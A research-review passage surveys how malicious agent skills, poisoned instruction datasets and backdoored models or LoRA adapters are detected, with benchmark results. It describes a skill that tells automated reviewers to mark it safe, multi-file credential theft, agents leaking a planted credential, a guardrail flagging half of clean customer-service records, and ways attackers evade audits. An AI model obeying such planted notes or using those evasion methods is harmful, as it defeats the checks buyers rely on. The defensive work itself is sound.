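*MalSkillBench* allows the fairest comparison of existing tools. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills. They generated 3,214 of these with a language model and tested them in a sandbox, and most of the others came from real attacks. For benign skills, they used the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub. The table shows the true positive rates of five of the 12 detector configurations they tested, for all malicious skills and for two of the attack types.

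| Detector | Method | True positives, all | True positives, code | True positives, instructions | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many scanning engines | 21.6% | – | – | 0.1% |
| Cisco | Static rules | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Cisco | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
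| Sentry | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |

Static rules run quickly and take little compute, but they miss most attacks written in natural language and can miss malicious code that looks normal. Chen, Ji and colleagues built a static detector that caught 93% of data-theft skills in their own test set but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because ordinary clean-up scripts use the same commands. When they ran it on 138,133 real skills, it flagged 1.75%, and the highest-scoring were mostly legitimate security tools.

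The last three detectors in the table find far more because they use a language model, which can judge whether an action suits the skill's stated purpose. The abstract of *MalSkillBench* says that the strongest detector "collapses" on instruction attacks, but in the paper's results Sentry scores 97.6% on them. Sentry's weakness is false alarms. In a collection like that of Liu and colleagues, with 157 malicious skills among 98,380, it would find about 154 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 23,000 others if its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

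Another weakness of language model reviewers is that attackers can put instructions for them in a skill. One skill in VirusTotal's collection contained a note telling automated reviewers that the skill had passed an audit and that they should mark it safe.

VirusTotal's very low false positive rate is probably an underestimate, because every benign skill in the benchmark had already passed ClawHub's screening, which Wang, Wang and colleagues note uses VirusTotal. Its true positive rate depends heavily on the sample. On the 703 real attacks alone, the rate rises from 21.6% to 87.9% because most of them deliver known kinds of malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those malware attacks but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly.

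*MalSkillBench* includes no detector based mainly on a sandbox, so the best evidence on that method comes from Liu and colleagues. Their sandbox flagged 605 of the 4,130 skills that they did not confirm as malicious, or 14.6%. If all 4,130 were benign, this would be the sandbox's false positive rate on skills that already looked suspicious. They could not measure a true positive rate, because they confirmed a skill as malicious only if the sandbox had flagged it.

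A sandbox result also depends on which agent runs the skill, because a skill may do no harm when the agent refuses its instructions but succeed with a more obedient agent. Chen, Ji and colleagues gave malicious skills to two older models and planted a fake credential for them to steal. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked it in one of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models had different sets of skills, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

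Detectors may also do much worse on skills from an unfamiliar source. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 9,740 skills from public datasets and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. The best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when tested on a random selection. On three datasets it had not trained on, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of benign ones, because it had partly learned what each source's skills looked like.

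On the same three datasets, a static version of Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. This detection rate is far below the 35.6% in *MalSkillBench*, but the test on these three datasets gave the scanner only the main instruction text and counted only its more serious warnings.

The *MalSkills* detector also combines static rules with a language model, but it first lists every sensitive operation in a skill, such as reading a password file or sending data, and then traces whether the output of one feeds into another. This helps it detect attacks spread over several files. In one example, the theft is split across three files: the instructions ask for a diagnostic report, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script sends it away.

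On 200 real skills, the detector had a false positive rate of 5% and an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.93. If half of the 200 were malicious, it detected about 91% of the malicious ones. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran it on 150,108 skills, it flagged 620, and they confirmed by hand that 400 of these were malicious. At a 5% false positive rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500, so the harmless skills in the test set were probably harder to classify than ordinary ones. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed among the other 149,488.

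## Screening an instruction dataset before training

Unlike a malicious skill, which can do harm as soon as an agent loads it, a poisoned dataset does nothing until somebody trains on it, so the buyer has time to find and delete the poisoned examples. The buyer rarely knows what the poison looks like, so screening methods test for a side effect of poisoning, such as odd wording or a group of answers that are too alike. They miss poisoned examples that lack the side effect they test for.

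A screen can be useful without finding every poisoned example. It has to remove enough of them that the model doesn't learn the backdoor, while keeping enough clean data for the dataset to be worth using. It can't help against a backdoor already in the base model. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

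### Text rules and perplexity

The screening methods that take the least compute need only the text. A word-frequency filter counts how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect one. Draganov and colleagues tuned such a filter to flag about 5% of an ordinary dataset. When the trigger was an invented word, the filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. It failed on their Phantom Transfer data, in which a teacher model's hidden preference affects the wording of ordinary answers. It flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of those examples, compared with 3.6% of clean data.

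Perplexity filters look for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum over tokens of ln p(token given the tokens before it))

A program called ONION deletes each word in turn and recalculates the perplexity. Deleting a meaningless trigger word makes the rest of the sentence much more probable, so a large fall in perplexity suggests a trigger. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tested ONION on two translation datasets and a set of questions about short passages. It flagged every example with a rare-word trigger, but also 58.7% to 85.4% of the clean ones. They used a threshold of zero, which was very sensitive. A stricter one would have raised fewer false alarms but might have missed some triggers.

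ONION can't find a trigger made of ordinary words, and poisoned text can even have a lower perplexity than clean text. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built datasets that raise a model's score on a standard test while installing a backdoor, which gives developers a reason to use them. One trigger was the layout of the options in a multiple-choice question. In the other two tasks it was a topic, such as AI in a collection of tweets. An older language model, GPT-2, then measured the perplexity of the inputs:

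| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poisoned examples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Sensitive but harmless requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The last column is for a filter that flags examples with high perplexity and wrongly flags at most 5% of clean ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for low perplexity might have done better, and the poisoned summaries that Chaudhari and colleagues wrote also had lower perplexity than clean ones. But a buyer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to discard the examples with high perplexity or those with low perplexity.

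Some buyers rewrite every example instead, hoping to destroy the trigger. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase their poisoned exam questions. This removed all the rare-token triggers and almost all the invisible characters, but triggers based on the option layout always survived, and those based on the topic of AI survived in at least 99.58% of cases. Rewriting the inputs also leaves the payload in the responses. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues translated the inputs into another language and back, the attack still succeeded between 58.4% and 83.3% of the time on the translation tasks and more than 90% of the time on the questions. The model's ordinary translations also got worse.

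### Asking a model to judge each example

A guardrail model reads one example at a time and outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". It can find poisoned examples that contain openly harmful content. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models on the agent records described earlier. The table shows the results for records that the attacker had poisoned directly.

| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned records flagged | Web, clean records flagged | Tool use, poisoned records flagged | Tool use, clean records flagged |
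|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

All four found less than 8% of the poisoned records. On the tool-use records, each flagged clean records more often than poisoned ones, so deleting the flagged records would have slightly increased the share of poison. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged over half of the clean tool-use records because customer service conversations contain addresses and card details, which it treats as a privacy problem even when nobody misuses them.

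AprielGuard was the best of the four at telling poisoned web records from clean ones. If a developer used it on 45,000 web records, 454 of them poisoned, it would flag about 14 of the poisoned records (3.19%) and about 280 of the clean ones (0.62%). About 440 poisoned records would remain. Boisvert and colleagues saw some effect with only 225 poisoned records and an attack success rate of 99.1% with 454, so this filter would probably make almost no difference.

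If n is the number of poisoned records and m is the smallest number that has any effect, a filter has to leave fewer than m of them:

detection rate needed > 1 − m/n

With m = 225 and n = 454, the filter would have to find just over half of the poisoned records, or about 16 times the share that AprielGuard found. The filter would have to find over 90% if the attacker supplied 2,250 poisoned records (5% of the dataset), and over 98% if the attacker supplied 11,250 (25%). The attacker chooses n, so a detection rate that is high enough for one dataset may be too low for another. The value of m also depends on the model, the payload and the learning rate.

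The guardrail models did better in one test on records from a manipulated environment, where a planted instruction had misled the teacher model:

| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned records flagged | Web, clean records flagged | Tool use, poisoned records flagged | Tool use, clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
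| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard found 69.3% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms, probably because these records openly contain an instruction aimed at the agent. Removing the records it found would still leave about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned records (Boisvert and colleagues say 372). To leave only 225, it would have needed to find about 82%. This comparison is rough because the 225 came from a different dataset with a different trigger.

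Deleting every tool-use record that GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged would have removed 42 of the 200 poisoned records and about half of the clean data. That would have left 158 poisoned records, more than the 100 that had been enough for the direct attack.

### Were the guardrails the wrong tool?

Developers train guardrail models to recognise things like hate speech and dangerous requests, and a call that sends data to a server is neither. Boisvert and colleagues argue that such a call is malicious only in light of the user's goal and the agent's earlier steps. So the results are good evidence against relying on an off-the-shelf guardrail, but weak evidence about what a model could do if told what to look for.

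Boisvert and colleagues also prompted three versions of GPT-5 to judge the actions of trained agents as they worked. This tested monitoring, but screening records requires much the same judgement.

| Judge | Web, malicious actions flagged | Web, normal actions flagged | Tool use, malicious actions flagged | Tool use, normal actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
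| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

Two of the judges did very well on the web tasks, so a language model can recognise this payload in some settings. None of the three was usable on the tool-use tasks. A customer service agent routinely handles personal data, and the judges couldn't reliably distinguish theft of that data from the agent's normal work.

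A much simpler check, listing every outside address in the dataset, might have exposed the poisoned records, because each one sent data to an address the attacker had chosen. The developer would still need to know which addresses belonged there. Boisvert and colleagues did not include this check among their defences.

Telling a judge model about the attack helps only if the model can then recognise the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks in which harmless-looking answers carry a secret code. When given the code, GPT-5 removed all the encoded examples and no clean ones. But when they gave GPT-5.1-mini a full description of the Phantom Transfer attack, it found no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

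They also trained a classifier on labelled samples of the poison itself. It had five categories to choose from and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they deleted everything it didn't classify as clean, the attack's success rate in GPT-4.1 mini fell from 59% to zero for Stalin and from 66% to 34% for Catholicism, but didn't change for the United Kingdom. A real buyer would have no labelled samples to train on.

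Poisoned examples can also be entirely truthful and harmless, so checking their content won't reveal them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied a service that trains a model on examples its users contribute. A malicious user contributes ordinary questions with their answers. For each one, the user adds a second example in which somebody requests a question on that topic and receives the same question. This makes the trained model more likely to repeat other users' questions when somebody names a topic. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the researchers could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

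Researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones and tested existing methods for filtering data and finding anomalies. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which a detector would get if it flagged 100 examples and about 38 of them were poisoned. Their main experiments computed the training loss on all tokens, a setting that weakened the planted-word attacks described earlier but also teaches a model to reproduce users' questions.

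### Clustering similar examples

Clustering methods look for examples that are unusually similar to each other. A model converts each example into a list of numbers, usually its internal activations or an embedding (a numerical summary of the text's meaning), so that similar examples end up close together. The software then groups nearby examples and discards the groups that look planted. This can find poisoned examples that read normally, but only if they share a feature that clean examples lack.

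*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an older clustering method called CUBE on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. CUBE found at least 98.2% of the poisoned examples but also flagged many clean ones. In a set of 5,000 trivia questions, it found all 500 poisoned examples and flagged about 1,500 clean ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced the false alarms by comparing answers before clustering them. Their method, RFTC, has four steps:

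1. A small model that the buyer trusts answers every input in the dataset.
2. The software splits each response in the dataset into sentences and measures how many two-word sequences each sentence shares with the trusted model's answer. It keeps an example as suspicious if any sentence has very little overlap.
3. It turns the suspicious responses into lists of word weights, in which rare words count for more, and clusters them.
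4. It treats the most loosely packed cluster as clean and discards the others.

In the RFTC tests, attackers added one of a few fixed malicious sentences to otherwise normal responses. No correct translation would contain that sentence, so the poisoned responses failed the comparison with the trusted model's output and then clustered tightly. With poison rates from 1% to 5%, RFTC found between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples in the main tests, with a false positive rate of 0.0%. Even a weak trusted model with 2 million parameters let the comparison step find all the poisoned examples, although it wrongly marked 29.7% of clean examples as suspicious, about twice as many as larger models did.

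RFTC was less reliable outside the main tests. On a sample of 10,000 translations with a poison rate of 1%, it found only 65.4% of the examples with a rare-word trigger. It also discarded 9.42% of one dataset that contained no poison. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison step works best when a question has a limited range of correct answers. Two unpoisoned poems with the same title may share no two-word sequence, so almost every poem would look suspicious.

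Phantom Transfer's poisoned data contains no repeated sentence for a filter to find. Draganov and colleagues tried four methods that search embeddings for clusters or outliers. After filtering, the attack's average success in GPT-4.1 mini was between 50% and 63%, compared with 60% when they removed a random tenth of the data instead. The test was difficult for clustering because every example was poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare with. But a buyer could face the same situation, since one person may have written the whole dataset.

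### Gradients and influence

Gradient methods measure how training on an example would change a model, rather than analysing the example's text. The gradient of the loss for one example is the set of numbers that determines how training on it would adjust each weight. Software can calculate the gradient without changing the weights, so the buyer doesn't need a trial training run.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes GraCeFul, a method that converts each training example's gradient into frequencies, sorts the examples into two clusters based on the results, and discards the smaller cluster.

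GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, gives each example its own score:

1. It computes the gradient for the model's final weight matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token, and keeps one-eighth of the rows and columns.
2. It breaks this matrix into separate directions of change and measures the strength of the 16 strongest. These strengths are the matrix's singular values.
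3. It divides each strength by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, then calculates how evenly the change is spread:

score = −(sum over j of p_j × ln p_j) / ln 16

4. It plots the scores for the whole dataset, finds the gap between the low and high groups, and discards every example above it.

A score of 0 means one direction accounts for the whole change, and a score of 1 means all directions are equally strong. With only four directions, for example, shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.51 (dividing by ln 4), while shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.99. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because they have to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload.

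The researchers compared the three methods on four datasets with four kinds of trigger. The last column shows the average share of examples that each method discarded from unpoisoned datasets.

| Method | Poisoned examples found | F1 score | Discarded from clean datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 0.31–0.71 | 26.6% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 0.94–1.00 | 20.6% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 0.70–1.00 | 2.8% |

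After GradSentry's filtering, the attack failed in all 16 combinations. GradSentry also found all the poisoned examples at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, whereas GraCeFul and CUBE did badly once most of the data was poisoned. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GradSentry takes between 20 and 50 milliseconds per example, so screening 50,000 examples would take at most 42 minutes. On one dataset, GraCeFul missed about 39 of 340 poisoned examples, yet the attack still failed. This supports the idea that a filter doesn't have to remove every poisoned example, as long as too few remain for the attack to work.

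These detectors are far better than the guardrail models at the task they were tested on, but that task was narrow. Every attack in the *GradSentry* experiments added the same unrelated sentence and web address to a correct answer. The gradient formula suggests that the method may partly be measuring answer length. Each response token adds one direction to the matrix, so a six-token answer can't score above ln 6 / ln 16, or 0.65, which is below GradSentry's default threshold of 0.7 for datasets with no clear gap. Answers to factual questions are often only a few words long, and the added sentence makes them much longer. A poisoned essay as long as the clean essays around it would be a harder test.

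Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works and adjusts the poisoned examples to lower their scores. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples. But the attacker kept the same trigger and payload, so the test doesn't address the concern about length. Detection can also depend heavily on the task. GraCeFul found at least 88.5% of the poison in this study, but between 34% and 100% in the translation tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, depending on the dataset and trigger.

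Influence functions use gradients to answer a more specific question. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes them as a way to predict, with no retraining, what a model would output if its training data had contained one example more or one fewer. If f is the output in question, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, the effect of giving example i slightly more weight in training is approximately

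influence of i on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on i)

where H describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as the weights change. The result is a ranking of the training examples by their effect on that answer. This suits somebody who has already seen a model recommend an unknown company and wants to know which examples taught it to. A buyer who has no particular answer in mind can't choose f.

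### Signals from a trial training run

A buyer with enough computing power can train a model on the suspect dataset, use it to find the poisoned examples, and then discard the model. The usual signal is the loss on each example after a few passes through the data. If poisoned examples contradict what the model learns from the rest, it should learn them more slowly and their loss should stay high. This worked for Wan and colleagues, as long as they measured the loss early in training.

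Later attacks don't show this pattern. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the model refuse. After six passes through 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would. Refusing was easier for the model to learn than writing full answers, so the loss on the poisoned examples didn't stay high.

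Wu and colleagues got the opposite result to Wan and colleagues. After two passes, they compared the loss on poisoned and clean examples using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means that loss is no better than chance at telling them apart. They measured 0.029 for the exam questions and 0.000 for the other two datasets, so the poisoned examples nearly always had the lower loss. One simple rule covered all the poisoned examples in each dataset, and the model presumably learned it quickly.

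Discarding the examples with the lowest loss would therefore have worked very well on this poison, but it would have made things worse with the poison Wan and colleagues studied. A cautious buyer could inspect the examples with the highest and lowest losses, though this would cause more false alarms. Even that wouldn't help much if the poison were spread evenly across the range of losses, as the result for refusals suggests it can be.

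Another method trains a model on the suspect data, rewrites each input, and checks whether the model's output changes a lot. Rewriting should destroy the trigger, so the payload should disappear from the output. On the translation datasets, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that this method flagged between 6.8% and 62.8% of poisoned examples and between 23.9% and 53.7% of clean ones. In four of the six tests, it flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. It also needed about 250 times as much computation per example as RFTC.

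### Reviewing the dataset as a whole

Some patterns are invisible in single examples, so a reviewer may need to look at many at once. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples and list any suspicious themes, without telling it anything about the attack. The model then checked the whole dataset and flagged examples that matched a theme.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged |
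|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented trigger word | 100% | 6.0% |
| Clean data | – | 7.8% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | 0.1–1.2% | – |

This is a good result for the invented word, since the model hadn't been told what to look for. But the model also reported suspicious themes in clean data, so a list of themes isn't enough to show an attack. A sample of 1,000 could also miss a rare pattern. If 50 examples in a dataset of 100,000 were poisoned, the sample would have about a 60% chance of including none of them.

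*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses an AI agent that reads the dataset to work out what kind of attack it might contain, then questions the model as it was before and after training. The agent detected attacks whose harmful training examples were in a secret code. The method needs a finished model, so it can't save the cost of training, and the paper warns that new attacks may evade it. But reading the training data gives the agent some idea of which questions to ask. Somebody who downloads only the finished model doesn't have that guidance.

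## Auditing a finished model or adapter

Someone who downloads a finished model or adapter can't read the examples it was trained on, but they can run it, inspect its weights and, if they can get the base model, compare the two. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scans to find harmful code in model files, but these scans can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it is learned behaviour, not code.

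### Comparing a model with its base

In *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026), Sun and colleagues audit models that insert a planted word or sentence when doing one particular task, as in PoisonForge. The auditor doesn't know the task or the planted content, and sees only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model.

Honest fine-tuning also changes a model's wording on many tasks. The audit therefore narrows the search to a few tasks before looking for planted text:

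1. The auditor prepares a list of 141 writing tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. Both models read the prompt and this same continuation. At each position, software records the probabilities that each model gives to the next token. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from fine-tuning.
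3. The software measures the difference at each position, averages it over the task, and shortlists the three tasks with the highest averages.
4. Both models write 90 responses for each shortlisted task. The software lists strings of one to six words that occur in at least three of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.
5. If any of these strings appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit flags the model and reports the task and the string.

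Step 3 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is the fine-tuned model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and m = (p + q)/2, then

divergence = ½ × (sum over tokens of p ln(p/m)) + ½ × (sum over tokens of q ln(q/m))

The result is 0 when the two models agree completely and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. Step 5 uses a simple share:

coverage = fine-tuned responses containing the string / all fine-tuned responses

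A response counts only if the string contains a meaningful word that appears in neither that response's prompt nor any of the base model's responses.

Suppose the planted word is "Guatemala" and the task is writing poems. At one point in a poem, the base model gives "river" a probability of 1, while the fine-tuned model gives "river" and "Guatemala" 0.5 each. The value of m is then 0.75 for "river" and 0.25 for "Guatemala". The fine-tuned model's half of the formula comes to 0.072 and the base model's half to 0.144, so the divergence is 0.216. If the poem has eight positions and the models agree at the other seven, the average divergence is 0.027.

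If that is typical of poems and only one other task has a higher average, poems go on the shortlist. Each model then writes 90 poems. "Guatemala" appears in 63 of the fine-tuned model's poems and none of the base model's, so its coverage is 70% and the audit flags the fine-tuned model. Even if "moonlight" appeared in 80 of the fine-tuned model's poems, a single appearance in a base model poem would rule it out.

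### How often the comparison worked

The researchers tested 216 poisoned models, half from each of two families. A correct report had to name the target task.

| Model family | Poisoned models | Target task shortlisted | Correct reports | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 73 | 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 108 | 81 | 61 | 1 of 9 |

The audit gave a correct report for 117 of the 216 models, or 54%. In many of the others, the attack had failed and the model rarely produced the planted content. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses, the audit gave a correct report for 45, or 85%.

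Detection and attack success agree partly because Sun and colleagues used 60% as the threshold for both a successful attack and a flagged model. If a planted word is new to the base model and appears in 60% of the responses, its coverage must reach the threshold for flagging. But an advertiser might be satisfied with a brand name in 40% of responses, and the audit would usually pass that model as clean. A lower threshold would catch more of these weaker attacks but also flag more clean models.

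The audit flagged one of a wider set of 30 clean models, the same one in all three repeats. It flagged one or two of another 48 clean models, each trained on a different task. One false alarm came from the phrase "make sure", which the model had picked up from harmless training on dialogue summaries. Because the audit reports the recurring string, a person could dismiss an alarm like this fairly quickly.

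Both parts of the audit matter. Without the comparison with the base model's responses, the search for recurring text caught 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models when given the target task, but also falsely flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. When the audit searched all 141 tasks instead of the shortlist, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones, and took about 31 times as much computing time.

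Access to the models' internal activations didn't help much. Ranking tasks by the change in activations shortlisted the target task for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for output probabilities. Activations shortlisted the target task for all 108 when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but few buyers would have those.

### What the comparison assumes

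The auditor needs the base model, or at least a service that reports its token probabilities. The five most probable tokens at each position are enough, since using them put the target task on the shortlist for 76 of the 108 Llama models. The base model must also be clean, because a backdoor already in it would affect both models and might produce no difference between them.

The list of candidate tasks must include the attacker's target. When Sun and colleagues removed the target from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. In the other eight, the planted content had spread to other tasks, so the audit found it but named the wrong task.

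Even a target on the list can miss the shortlist if training on clean data has changed the model more on other tasks. In the main experiment, which used clean data from 20 tasks, the audit gave a correct report for eight of 12 poisoned models. With 40 or 100 tasks, it did so for at most two. Shortlisting ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but in the main experiment a shortlist of ten flagged three of eight clean models. A buyer who doesn't know what the model was trained on can't easily choose between the two shortlist lengths.

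The wording of the prompts matters too. The candidate prompts used the same instructions as the poisoned training examples. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, correct reports fell from 55 to 34 of the 108 Llama models. Part of this fall occurred because the attacks also worked less often, with their median success rate dropping from 59% to 47%.

An attacker who knows about the audit can vary the planted text so that no single string reaches 60%. The researchers trained 12 models to express the planted content in alternative wordings that shared no words, some surrounded by phrases that the base model often uses. Every attack became weaker, and the audit detected the two that still succeeded. In an earlier test, however, an attack that rotated through five aliases escaped detection because no single alias was common enough, even though over 60% of responses contained one of the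 five.

The attacker can also choose a word that the base model already uses. The second stage missed two of the three successful attacks that planted "Birds" in poems, even when given the task. Neither trick requires much skill, so the audit works better against careless attackers than against those who have read the paper.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

If a backdoor depends on a particular phrase, the auditor may be able to get the model to reveal it. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no base model, training data or knowledge of the payload. It works in four steps:

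1. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message of its own, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. It keeps the results from the largest group.
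3. It cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It compares the model's responses with and without the best candidates.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. The first uses attention, the set of weights that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the words of an ordinary prompt draw little on the trigger. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the scanner calculates

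average attention = (sum over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j of A_ij) / ((N − X) × X)

where A_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j. A low value is suspicious. The second signal is low entropy, which means that the model has become unusually sure of what to write next. The third is a large change in the output compared with the same prompt on its own.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Results varied among larger models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size or training method.

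According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 20%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and warns that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

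Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner on 18 of their task-poisoned models, and it flagged none. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean fine-tuned models. The first step still worked. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text from all 18 models, and for seven of them the full content was among the scanner's ten best candidates. But the task itself set off the behaviour, so there was no trigger phrase for the scanner to reconstruct. The scanner also flagged only two of four models that did have an explicit trigger phrase.

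A trigger can be even harder to recover when it is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor tied to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off. The experiment tested the idea that memorised text reveals the trigger, not the complete scanner, and each text was only 30 tokens long.

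### Auditing agents

An AI agent can choose its own tests instead of following a fixed procedure. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, which gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The experiment covered eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 separate audits of each. The table shows how the detection rate, at a false positive rate of at most 1%, depended on what the agent could use.

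| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the fine-tuned and original models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions, and a harmful-request test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All six tools | 56.2% |

The first row is closest to the situation of a buyer who has no training data. Most of these attacks caused harmful behaviour only when a request took a particular form, such as a secret code or a special system prompt, and without the data the agent had to guess that form.

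The figure of 56.2% is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false positive rate of 1% means one false accusation. With no false accusations allowed, the agent detected 6.2% of attacks using the full set of tools and 45.3% using the smaller set in the fourth row. Some of the false accusations were also partly fair, because harmless training had weakened the models' refusals.

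Repeating the audit improved detection in another experiment, in which a second agent reviewed ten audits before giving a final score. Using only the data and the models' answers to questions, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

### Why an adapter's weights can show a backdoor

An adapter is stored separately from its base model, so an auditor can directly examine the change it makes. In LoRA, the change to a weight matrix, ΔW, is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. If the adapter has rank 16, ΔW has at most 16 independent directions of change, and its singular values give their strengths.

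Training a simple backdoor repeatedly reinforces one link between a trigger and a payload, so it may put much of the adapter's strength into a single direction. An ordinary task usually requires many small adjustments. Two measures of this difference are the strongest direction's share of the total strength and the entropy of all the shares. The entropy is calculated as in the data filter GradSentry, but without dividing by ln 16. With four directions of strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, the largest share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.28. With strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the largest share rises to 0.7 and the entropy falls to 0.94.

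GradSentry relies on the opposite pattern, in which poisoned examples produce a more even spread. Both patterns can be real, because GradSentry measures how one example affects one training step, while an adapter holds the combined result of the whole training run.

### Weight statistics and trained classifiers

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. These were the two measures above, the strength of the change's strongest direction, the change's overall size, and how far a few extreme values stood out. They trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones, and the result was the same in all three model families tested.

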